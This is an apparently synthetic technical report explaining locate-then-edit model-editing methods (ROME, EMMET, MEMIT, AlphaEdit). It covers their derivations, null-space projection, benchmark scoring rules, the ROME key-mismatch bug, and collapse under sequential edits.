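# Locate-then-edit and null-space-constrained model editing: writing new facts while preserving old behaviour

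## How a fact is located, rewritten and tested

Model editing changes what a trained language model states about particular facts by altering a small part of its weights, without retraining the model. It should leave the model's other answers unchanged. Editing is useful because facts change, such as who is president, while a model keeps giving the answers it learned from its training text. Retraining a large model for every correction costs too much, and fine-tuning (a further round of training on new examples) often erases what the model learned earlier, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*.

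The methods in this report use locate-then-edit, which means they choose the layer and token position where the model recalls a fact, then compute a change to that layer's weights. They fall into two families. Hard-write editors (ROME, its batched form EMMET, and MEMIT) make fitting the new fact a requirement or a main term in the objective, and they penalise damage to old associations without forbidding it. Null-space editors (AlphaEdit and its successors) allow only weight changes in directions that old associations do not use, or barely use. Both families locate facts first; *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists locating the influential layers as the opening step of its procedure. The families differ only in the last calculation, which produces the weight change.

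### The feed-forward layer as a memory

A model such as GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In this example, an editor has to change the object from Seattle to Paris.

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Needle" is split into "Need" and "le". For each token the model keeps a vector, the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to this vector, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from the feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward block multiplies the normalised hidden state h by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by another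 matrix, W.

k = σ(W_in h),  v = Wk

The editing methods change only the matrix W. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, treats W as a linear associative memory. The input vector k is the key, which encodes the subject. The output vector v is the value, which carries properties of that subject, such as the city where a landmark stands. If the columns of a matrix K are many keys and the columns of V are the matching values, W stores these associations to the extent that WK ≈ V.

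*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the MEMIT paper, goes further and assumes that training left W at the exact least-squares solution for all its pairs. W was not trained with that aim, so the assumption is best treated as a convenient model of the layer. Whether or not it holds, adding a matrix Δ to W changes the output for any key k by Δk. An edit made for the Space Needle therefore also changes the output for every other key that Δ does not map to zero.

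The editing methods take the key at the subject's last token, here "le". Tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so "le" is the earliest position where the model has the whole name, and the words after it cannot affect the vector there. The relation therefore has to enter through the value. Earlier text can still affect the key, so Meng and colleagues put twenty short random passages in front of the name and averaged the resulting keys. Without these prefixes, their combined test score fell from 89.2 to 86.1. An edit also works in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris does not change the answer to a prompt that names Seattle and asks for the landmark.

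### Choosing the layer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where the model recalls a fact. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, they save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one clean state, at one token and one layer. If the probability of the right answer recovers, that state carried information about the fact. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points. Feed-forward contributions at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points, and attention for only 1.6.

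A stronger tracing effect at a layer does not reliably mean that an edit there will work better. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, edited each with ROME at several layers, and compared the success of the edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success; adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as they could, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

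Newer results mostly support this. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work on further models in which the choice of layer again predicted editing success better than tracing scores did. Tracing results also change with wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got layers 16, 12 and 20. But the mismatch between tracing and editing success is not universal. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, the two rose and fell together across the layers of one model (correlation 0.98) and much less so in another (0.33).

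Tracing still seems useful as a rough guide. Hase and colleagues accept its evidence for the role of the subject's last token, and Meng and colleagues found in their MEMIT experiments that edits to late layers, where tracing effects were low, did considerably worse. To find the best layer, researchers can try them all and compare the results. Either way, they choose layers once per model, not for each fact. Fang and colleagues edit layers 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL, 3 to 8 of GPT-J and 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B, and they took their GPT settings from MEMIT. Any flaw in tracing therefore affects both families of methods and cannot explain why one outperforms the other.

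### Two steps: find a value, then solve for the weights

Once the layer and token are fixed, the editors change W without training it on the new sentence. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) describes this process as an unusual, two-step kind of fine-tuning.

The editor first searches for v*, the output that W would have to return for the edit to work. It freezes all the weights, treats the vector at "le" as adjustable, and uses gradient descent to change it until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". ROME's version of the search averages over the random prefixes and includes a penalty that keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was. Without a constraint of this kind, the model's idea of what the subject is can change. In one of Meng and colleagues' comparisons, a model fine-tuned to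 place Liberty Island in Scotland also began to describe it as a university campus. With the usual settings, the search takes at most 20 or 25 gradient steps. MEMIT runs it at the last of its chosen layers and then divides the required change among those layers.

Only now does W change. The residual, r = v* − Wk, is the difference between the value wanted and the value the weights now return. The editor needs a Δ that makes Δk close to r while keeping Δk₀ close to zero for every key k₀ worth preserving. Stack the new keys and values into matrices K1 and V1, and the preserved keys into K0. Two quantities then matter:

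fit error = ‖(W + Δ)K1 − V1‖²

preservation error = ‖ΔK0‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Both errors are quadratic in Δ, so a closed-form matrix formula gives the best Δ without further gradient descent. ROME and EMMET minimise the preservation error while holding the fit error at exactly zero. MEMIT minimises a weighted sum of the two errors. AlphaEdit restricts Δ to directions where the preservation error should vanish, then fits the new fact.

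### What stands in for everything else

Nobody has a list of the keys that a model relies on, and Meng and colleagues note in the MEMIT paper that they have no access to K0. But the formulas need only the key covariance, C = K0K0ᵀ, rather than the individual keys, because the preservation error equals the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. C is a square matrix with one row and one column per entry of a key, regardless of the number of keys. For any direction u of length one, uᵀCu is the sum of the squared components of the preserved keys along u. A large value means the direction is heavily used. If the value is close to zero, a weight change along u would barely disturb the sampled keys.

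To estimate C for ROME, Meng and colleagues ran randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model and recorded the key at every token until they had 100,000 keys. Every token in this sample has equal weight, including punctuation. MEMIT also uses 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text for GPT-J, and Fang and colleagues use the same number for AlphaEdit. They describe the columns of K0 as subject-relation-object triplets and credit the practice to MEMIT, but MEMIT's sample consists of vectors from running text.

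K0 is therefore a proxy, and C has the same gaps. Protecting these keys protects one layer's behaviour on encyclopaedic prose, which probably overlaps a good deal with everything else the model does. It may not protect a name that the sampled articles never mention, or a skill such as programming, because either might depend on directions that appear unused in C. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that null-space editors estimate the unused directions from a finite sample, so their protection is approximate. Hard-write editors compute their penalty from the same kind of sample and have the same limitation.

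### One solve or many

Batch editing solves for all the new facts at once, starting from the original weights. Sequential editing applies edits one after another, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. Liu and colleagues write the sequential case as a repeated update, W_{i+1} = f(W_i, k_{i+1}, v_{i+1}). A batch solution is the best joint compromise under the editor's objective, but it requires every fact in advance, whereas a sequential editor can add facts as they come in. However, a later solve may undo an earlier edit unless the method includes a history term, which penalizes changes to the outputs for previously edited keys.

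Many experiments fall between inserting all facts at once and inserting them one at a time. Fang and colleagues insert 2,000 facts in batches of 100, for 20 successive weight updates, and Gupta and colleagues insert 10,000 in batches of the same size, for 100 updates. One table in the MEMIT paper compares MEMIT, which receives 10,000 facts in a single batch, with ROME, which receives them one at a time. Because "10,000 edits" can mean anything from one update to 10,000, comparing results across papers requires checking the batch size.

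### The tests, and two ways to score them

Most papers use two datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction). Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test ROME. Each of its 21,919 records supplies a false statement to write into the model. The statements are deliberately false because a model gives them a low probability before the edit, so it cannot pass the test using what it learned in training. One record changes the position of Percy Snow, an American football linebacker, to goaltender. It includes paraphrases of the new statement, some preceded by an irrelevant sentence, and prompts about other linebackers, whose position should not change. ZsRE is a question-answering dataset, which "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" (MEMIT) uses to test the insertion of correct facts. Each ZsRE record pairs a statement with a rephrasing and an unrelated fact.

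Papers commonly report three scores. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt, generalisation is success on its paraphrases, and specificity is the share of answers about unedited facts that are correct or unchanged. Specificity on ZsRE is a poor measure of damage, as Meng and colleagues found with ROME, because its unrelated facts can be about anything, while damage tends to affect facts about subjects closely related to the edited one. Many papers add a fluency measure, which drops when the model starts repeating itself, and general tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

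The definition of a successful edit varies, which can make scores misleading. Under the comparison rule, which is usual for CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle", however small both probabilities are. Under the top-prediction rule, which is usual for ZsRE, "Paris" must be the single most probable continuation. If editing damages a model so much that its output no longer depends sensibly on the prompt, the model will still score near 50% under the comparison rule, by chance, but near zero under the top-prediction rule, where the right token has to beat tens of thousands of others.

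The published results in the table below show the pattern. Each cell gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity in per cent. The GPT-J figures come from Meng and colleagues' MEMIT paper, and the GPT-2 XL figures from Fang and colleagues. MEND is an older editor that trains a second network to predict weight changes.

| Model | CounterFact (comparison rule) | ZsRE (top-prediction rule) |
|---|---|---|
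| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 / 17.7 / 83.5 | 26.4 / 25.8 / 27.0 |
| GPT-J after 10,000 ROME edits | 50.2 / 50.4 / 50.2 | 21.0 / 19.6 / 0.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 | 22.2 / 31.3 / 24.2 |
| GPT-2 XL after 2,000 MEND edits | 50.8 / 50.8 / 49.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

Under the comparison rule, a ruined model scores higher on the new facts than an untouched one, because the untouched model still gives the true answer a higher probability. The warning sign of a ruined model is that all three scores are near 50. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT scored 49.7, 49.3 and 51.3 on Llama 3 8B after 10,000 sequential edits.

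Papers that use the same dataset may score it by different rules. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) uses the top-prediction rule on CounterFact as well. Under that rule, an unedited Qwen3-4B scores 0.3 for efficacy, and several editors that have collapsed by 10,000 edits score 0.0, so a score of 50 in one paper and 0 in another can describe equally broken models. The rule also affects specificity. The unedited Qwen3-4B scores only about 14, so a similar score after editing would not be evidence of damage.

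## Hard-write editors: fitting the new fact first

Once an editor has the key k and the residual r, it only has to compute the weight change Δ. ROME and EMMET require Δ to fit the new fact, while MEMIT only penalizes a poor fit.

### ROME: writing one fact exactly

Many different weight changes would write a single fact exactly. ROME picks the one with the smallest preservation error:

minimise ‖ΔK0‖² subject to Δk = r

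This formulation comes from *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024). Meng and colleagues originally minimised the total error on the old key-value pairs and assumed that W was already the least-squares solution for them. Both formulations give the same Δ, but the newer one needs no assumption about how training arrived at W.

The usual tool for a minimum under a condition is a Lagrangian, which adds the condition to the objective with an unknown vector of multipliers, Λ. With the preservation error written in terms of the key covariance C, it is

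L = ½ tr(ΔCΔᵀ) − Λᵀ(Δk − r)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero. This gives ΔC = Λkᵀ, and since C is symmetric, Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Putting this into the condition Δk = r gives Λ = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The denominator is a single number and the numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so the matrix has rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing. When a key enters the layer, the row vector measures how closely that key resembles the subject's key, k, and the layer adds that proportion of r to its output, which is exactly one when the key is k itself.

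C⁻¹ determines which keys count as similar to the subject's key. Any key can be split into components along the eigenvectors of C, which are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue measures how heavily the preserved keys use that direction. C⁻¹ divides each component by its eigenvalue, so if preserved keys use one direction a hundred times as heavily as another, the component along it shrinks a hundred times as much. The edit therefore responds mainly to the parts of the subject's key that ordinary text seldom produces. A simpler formula, rkᵀ/(kᵀk), would write the fact just as exactly and with the smallest possible change to the weights. But it does not account for which directions the preserved keys use, so it disturbs those keys at least as much as ROME does, and usually more.

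### The least damage an exact write can do

Substituting ROME's Δ into the preservation error gives

‖ΔK0‖² = |r|² / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

No exact write can do less damage by this measure. The denominator is a sum over the eigenvectors of C of the squared component of k along each one, divided by its eigenvalue. One sizeable component in a little-used direction, where the eigenvalue is small, is enough to make the sum large and the damage small. If k lies entirely in directions with large eigenvalues, every exact write does a lot of damage.

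The minimum is zero only if r is zero, so there is nothing to edit, or if the key has a component orthogonal to every preserved key. In the second case C has an eigenvalue of zero and therefore no inverse, so ROME's formula does not apply, but a Δ acting only on that component would write the fact without changing the output for any preserved key. ROME assumes that C has an inverse. Gupta and colleagues point out that this holds once K0 contains as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. ROME therefore guarantees that an exact write changes the outputs for the sampled keys as little as possible, but it sets no limit on how large that change may be.

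The edit adds a multiple of the same vector r to the output for every other key k′. That multiple is (kᵀC⁻¹k′)/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so the edit pushes a landmark whose key resembles the Space Needle's partly away from Seattle and towards Paris.

The side effect of a single edit is usually too weak to change many other answers. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, restoring the model after each edit. Efficacy was 100.0 and generalisation 96.4, while specificity fell from 78.1 before editing to 75.4. On GPT-J, specificity fell from 83.0 to 78.9. Ordinary fine-tuning of one GPT-J layer also reached an efficacy of 100.0, but its specificity was 10.3. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME-edited model described Curie as a physician in several wordings. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics, much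 as it had before the edit.

The equality Δk = r holds only at one layer and for one vector, the key averaged over random prefixes. A real prompt produces a somewhat different key, so the layer returns a value that only approximates the target.

### EMMET: an exact write for a batch

Gupta and colleagues extended ROME to many facts at once and named the result EMMET. If the new keys form the columns of K and their residuals the columns of R, the condition becomes ΔK = R. The same derivation, with one vector of multipliers per fact, gives

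Δ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

For one fact, this is ROME's formula. When there are several facts, the number in ROME's denominator becomes a square matrix with one row per fact, and the smallest possible preservation error is tr(R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹Rᵀ).

This matrix has an inverse only if no new key is a combination of the others. Even then, if two subjects have almost the same key but need different values, Δ needs very large weights to change its output sharply over such a small distance. Gupta and colleagues found that the matrix was often so close to having no inverse that rounding errors could make the result unreliable, so they added a constant, α = 0.1, to each entry on its diagonal.

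The fix makes the write inexact. For a single fact, the layer writes only the fraction kᵀC⁻¹k/(kᵀC⁻¹k + α) of the residual. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) expresses this fraction as E/(1 + E), where E is the "editability" of the key, and shows that edits with higher editability succeed more often. Its method, GEdit, adjusts the regularisation for each edit so that E equals 1.25. By that formula, the layer writes about 56% of the residual, even though the constraint is nominally hard.

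### MEMIT: a weighted compromise

MEMIT drops the condition and minimises a weighted sum of the preservation and fit errors:

λ‖ΔK0‖² + ‖ΔK − R‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives λΔC + (ΔK − R)Kᵀ = 0. Collecting the terms in Δ yields

Δ = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT minimizes the total error under this weighting, but it does not guarantee a close fit for any particular fact. If a new fact conflicts with many old keys or with other facts in the batch, the formula may leave much of that fact's residual unwritten.

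The weight λ sets the balance between old keys and new ones. Meng and colleagues replace the sum C with the average of kkᵀ over the Wikipedia sample and set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J. In effect, the old keys count as 15,000 typical keys, which far outweighs a single new fact but is only 1.5 times the weight of 10,000 new facts. In their tests, raising λ steadily improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalisation, and the combined score peaked at a λ of around 10,000.

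MEMIT is closer to EMMET than the two objectives suggest. An identity that Liu and colleagues use turns MEMIT's formula into

Δ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K + λI)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. As λ shrinks to zero, this becomes exactly the ROME and EMMET update. But it is also EMMET's stabilised formula, with λ in place of α. The version of EMMET that Gupta and colleagues stabilised for their batch tests is therefore MEMIT with a different setting.

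This probably explains why Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT and EMMET scored almost identically on edited facts and degraded Llama 2 7B by similar amounts on general language tasks. They had expected EMMET's exact constraint to do less harm to a model's other abilities than MEMIT's approximate one. Both editors reached the same peak performance, but EMMET needed a larger weight on preservation, which Gupta and colleagues attributed to its stronger constraint. A simpler reason is that, with α at 0.1, the two formulas produce the same Δ whenever EMMET's preservation weight is ten times MEMIT's. If the constraint were truly exact, that weight would cancel out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether exactness helps.

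MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, on the view that several small changes are safer than one large one. In GPT-J, the search first finds the target hidden state after layer 8. The editor then writes a sixth of the difference between the current and target states at layer 3. It recomputes the model's activations, because a change in one layer alters the keys in every later layer, and writes a fifth of the remaining difference at layer 4. It continues this way up to layer 8, where it writes all that remains.

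Spreading edits across layers is separate from the choice of objective, since ROME and EMMET can do it too. When Gupta and colleagues confined ROME and MEMIT to one layer and made single edits, both had a combined score of 92.3 on GPT-J. On one layer, MEMIT could handle batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama 2 7B. Spreading improved results for larger batches in the two GPT models but not in Llama.

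### Ten thousand facts in one batch

In MEMIT's best-known result, from 2022, Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-J in a single batch. Efficacy was 96.7 and generalisation 89.7, while specificity fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6. ROME, applied to the same facts in sequence, reached an efficacy of 21.0, and fine-tuning reached 69.6.

The loss of specificity is clearer on CounterFact, where MEMIT's efficacy was 98.9 after 10,000 edits but its specificity fell from 83.5 to 73.7. Specificity fell by a similar amount in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. With small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better to paraphrases than MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's equality constraint, but its specificity was slightly lower. ROME's performance held steady up to 10 edits and was declining by 32.

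A high ZsRE score can overstate what a model has learned. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) wrote ZsRE facts in their original question form and found that about 70% of the successful edits failed to appear when the prompt was an ordinary unfinished sentence. In one case, after a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL answered "Harvard University" when asked which college Herb Pomeroy attended, but continued with Oxford when given the start of a sentence about his college.

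### One edit after another

The same paper by Gupta and colleagues tested what happens when edits accumulate. They used ROME to insert CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time, in four random samples of 1,000. Nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but specificity fell steadily and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model abruptly lost almost all the inserted facts and could no longer do simple tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive.

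A single edit caused each breakdown. When Gupta and colleagues made the same edit to an untouched model, it broke that model too and moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. They called these "disabling edits" and concluded that such edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME. With MEMIT, also applied one fact at a time, GPT-J lasted for about 1,400 edits and lost roughly a third as many earlier facts as with ROME. Facts that broke the model late in a MEMIT sequence did not break it when they were edited first.

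The disabling edits turned out to come from ROME's code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the program mixed two versions of the key: the average over random prefixes, k, and the key from the bare prompt, k°. It computed

Δ = (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

In the correct formula, the denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive. If the two k's are different vectors, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes Δ very large.

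Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found and measured the same error. For facts that broke GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04, against 9.60 for normal facts. Almost all of these facts in the GPT models had a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, and its key is quite unlike the key of the same word after a prefix. In the worst case, one edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) from 69 to over 26,000. With the averaged key used throughout, the maximum perplexity was 71.

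The repaired code kept the model intact, but it showed that ROME guarantees the new fact only for the key it writes to. On the facts that had caused a collapse, efficacy in GPT-2 XL was only 5%, because the test prompts had no prefix and so produced a different key. When Yang and colleagues added a random prefix to the prompts, efficacy rose to 100%.

With the error fixed, ROME withstands many more edits. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the corrected version, r-ROME, scored 97.9 for efficacy, 96.2 for generalisation and 59.5 for specificity, compared with 62.4, 59.1 and 52.1 for the original code. The 2022 comparison with MEMIT predates the correction, so the bug probably explains at least part of ROME's poor result there. But r-ROME still damages the model gradually. Its specificity was higher, at 80.6, when each edit started from a fresh model, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge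 that the edited weights keep growing and general abilities keep declining.

Later tests disagree about which editor is more robust. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME retained none of its edits after 25 in GPT-2 XL. ROME also collapsed in GPT-J, where MEMIT kept all of its edits at every recorded checkpoint. A collapse that early seems more likely to come from the old code than from ROME's formula.

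MEMIT did much worse on another model. In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) edited Llama 2 7B with ZsRE facts one at a time and ran eight general benchmarks, including reasoning and programming. The unedited model averaged 32.7. With MEMIT, the average was 32.6 after 10 edits, 20.3 after 20 and 3.1 after 100; with ROME, it was still 18.3 after 100. After 100 edits, about 88% of MEMIT's newest edits still succeeded, but the model had lost nearly all the earlier ones, so a test of only the latest fact would have missed the collapse. MEMIT's 1,400 edits on GPT-J are therefore a poor guide to other models, and its success with a large batch does not carry over to long sequences. Its objective for each new edit includes the Wikipedia keys but not the keys of earlier edits.

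### Writing is not erasing

Even a successful edit seems to leave the old fact in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a way to undo edits without knowing which facts had changed. They used 3,000 CounterFact edits to train a mask, which sets selected weights in an edited matrix to zero, and then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits not used in training.

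The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. Across GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, it made the original answer more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of the unseen ROME edits and 70% to 78% of the unseen MEMIT edits. Under a stricter test, the model's single most probable answer was again its pre-edit answer for 60% to 78% of unseen edits. If an edit has made a model state that Marie Curie discovered krypton, a mask trained on other facts cannot supply the word "radium", so that answer must have survived elsewhere in the model.

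This is unsurprising given the formulas, because an editor adds Δ to W in one layer or a few and leaves the weights of every other layer unchanged. Holmov and colleagues propose that the edit produces an unusually strong signal, later attention layers focus on it, and the original fact no longer reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, the signal at the edited layer was 35 times its normal size. When they kept the mask in place during ROME editing, success fell from 98% to 38%. This fits their account, although blocking part of a layer might hinder any edit to that layer.

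Edits can also leave a visible trace. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's update to identify the edited layer, and the edited weight matrix to identify the changed relation. Both results count against using ROME to remove private or dangerous information, though Gupta and colleagues note that it is widely used in unlearning research. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, which also adds its change to the existing weights.

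## The null-space constraint: changing only unused directions

ROME can write a new fact without changing the outputs for preserved keys only if the new key has a component at right angles to all those keys. AlphaEdit, the first null-space editor, fits new facts using only such components, or components in directions that the preserved keys barely use.

### Directions that no preserved key uses

For example, a layer's keys might have three entries, and the columns of K0 might be the preserved keys (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The first two entries of each key are equal. The row vector (1, −1, 0) subtracts the second entry from the first, so multiplying it by any of these keys gives zero. The row vectors that give zero for every preserved key make up the left null space of K0, which editing papers usually call just the null space. In this example, it consists of the multiples of (1,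 −1, 0).

If every row of a weight change Δ lies in the null space, then ΔK0 = 0, and the proof that the edit is harmless takes one line:

(W + Δ)K0 = WK0 + ΔK0 = WK0

The layer returns exactly the same value as before for every preserved key, however large Δ is. Δ can still change the output for a new key. For example, if its rows are (3, −3, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), the output for the new key (3, 1, 0), whose first two entries differ by 2, changes by (6, −2). The output for the new key (1, 1, 5) cannot change, because that key lies in directions that the preserved keys already use.

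An editor stores the key covariance C = K0K0ᵀ instead of K0, but the two matrices have the same null space. If ΔK0 = 0, then ΔC = ΔK0K0ᵀ = 0. Conversely, if ΔC = 0, then the preservation error ‖ΔK0‖² is zero, because it equals the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. This error is the sum of the squared entries of ΔK0, so every entry must be zero. In the example, C has eigenvalues of about 10.9, 1.1 and 0, and (1, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.

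### An idea from continual learning

The constraint comes from continual learning, in which researchers train one network on a series of tasks and try to keep it from forgetting the earlier ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, worked with image classifiers. After each task, their algorithm adds the inputs of every layer to a running covariance matrix for that layer. During the next task, it projects each step computed by Adam, a standard optimiser, into the null space of that matrix before changing the weights.

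Wang and colleagues proved that keeping each layer's weight changes in the null space preserves the whole network's output for old images. The first layer receives the same images as before, so its output for them doesn't change. The second layer therefore also receives the same inputs as before, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the final output.

The argument also covers an editor that changes several layers of a language model, provided the preserved sample includes the keys of every token in a passage. If a token's keys are missing, its output may change, and attention can carry that change into the keys of later tokens.

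Real data rarely have eigenvalues of exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues used an approximate null space, made up of directions whose eigenvalues are at most a certain multiple of the smallest one. A higher multiple leaves more room for learning but allows more forgetting. On 25 tasks built from the TinyImageNet dataset, raising the multiple from 10 to 50 increased the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 6.05 to 11.57 points. Average accuracy over all tasks rose slightly from 58.28% to 59.1%, then fell to 57.14%. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing such methods, still lists the limited room for new learning as a weakness of the approach.

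### Building the projector

Fang and colleagues carried this construction over to model editing. They decompose C into its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above a threshold of 0.01, and put the rest into the columns of a matrix Û. The projector is

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps the part that lies in unused directions and removes the rest. In the example, P turns (3, 1, 0) into (1, −1, 0) and turns each preserved key into zero. P is symmetric, and applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, so P² = P. If an editor chooses any matrix D and adds Δ = DP to the weights, the change in the layer's output depends only on the part of the key that lies in unused directions.

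The threshold is necessary because, as *LOKI* (2026) points out, C may have no eigenvalue of exactly zero, which would leave no null space to edit in. But with a threshold τ, the proof guarantees only that the preservation error is at most τ‖Δ‖², rather than zero, so the size of the weight change matters again.

Since P depends only on the preserved keys, an editor can compute it once per model and reuse it for any list of facts. *LOKI* lists the initial sampling, which every new model requires, as a drawback of both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. After that, the projection adds almost no time. Fang and colleagues measured 223.24 seconds with AlphaEdit for a batch of 100 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, against 222.51 seconds with MEMIT.

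### Solving for the weight change

AlphaEdit's objective has no term for the preserved keys, because P already takes care of them. It minimises

‖DPK1 − R‖² + ‖DP‖² + ‖DPKp‖²

K1 holds the new keys and R their residuals, while Kp holds the keys of facts edited earlier in the sequence. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero and using P² = P gives

(DPK1 − R)K1ᵀP + DP + DPKpKpᵀP = 0

The weight change is Δ = DP. Collecting the terms in Δ yields

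Δ(KpKpᵀP + K1K1ᵀP + I) = RK1ᵀP

and therefore

Δ = RK1ᵀP(KpKpᵀP + K1K1ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The inverse always exists because the sum of the first two terms has no negative eigenvalues, and adding the identity matrix I raises each eigenvalue by one.

**The projection.** The role of P is easiest to see for a single fact with no earlier edits. An equivalent form of the solution, which *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) derives, then reduces to

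Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

ROME's formula uses C⁻¹ instead of P and omits the 1 in the denominator. C⁻¹ gives each direction a weight that falls gradually as preserved keys use it more. P gives a weight of one to directions below the threshold and zero to those above it, so even a direction just above the threshold is unavailable to the edit.

P is fixed before the first edit, so it doesn't protect facts that the editor writes later. Every edit uses the same unused directions, so a later edit could overwrite an earlier one. The history term, KpKpᵀ, discourages this by penalising changes to the outputs for earlier keys. Fang and colleagues derive it by assuming that the weights already return the intended value for every earlier fact. If an earlier write was incomplete, the term preserves the incomplete version. The term is also only a penalty, as in MEMIT, so a new fact can still displace an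 old one if the two conflict. Liu and colleagues tested such a term on MEMIT, using ZsRE facts and Llama 3 8B, and found that performance over long sequences of edits improved steadily as they phased it in.

The identity matrix comes from the ridge penalty ‖DP‖², which penalizes large weight changes. Without the identity matrix, the matrix in brackets would have no inverse, since P maps every used direction to zero. The penalty also limits the preservation error that the threshold allows, because that error can grow with the size of Δ. *FisherEdit* (2026) examines whether this penalty, rather than the projection, accounts for most of AlphaEdit's protection.

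The ridge penalty makes the write inexact, so AlphaEdit does not guarantee that a new fact will fit, even though its objective no longer weighs the fit against the preserved keys. For a single fact, the layer adds only the fraction kᵀPk/(1 + kᵀPk) of the residual. Here kᵀPk is the squared length of the part of the key that lies in unused directions, so a subject whose key lies mostly in used directions is hard to edit. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* reports that AlphaEdit's default ridge strength is 10, where the formula above has 1. The paper's own method, GEdit, chooses an average strength close to 10 to reach its target editability.

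### Projecting a finished update is a different method

Fang and colleagues summarise AlphaEdit as projecting a weight change onto the null space before adding it to the model. This summary could also describe a simpler procedure, which computes MEMIT's update as usual and then multiplies it by P. Both procedures protect the preserved keys, but they fit the new fact differently.

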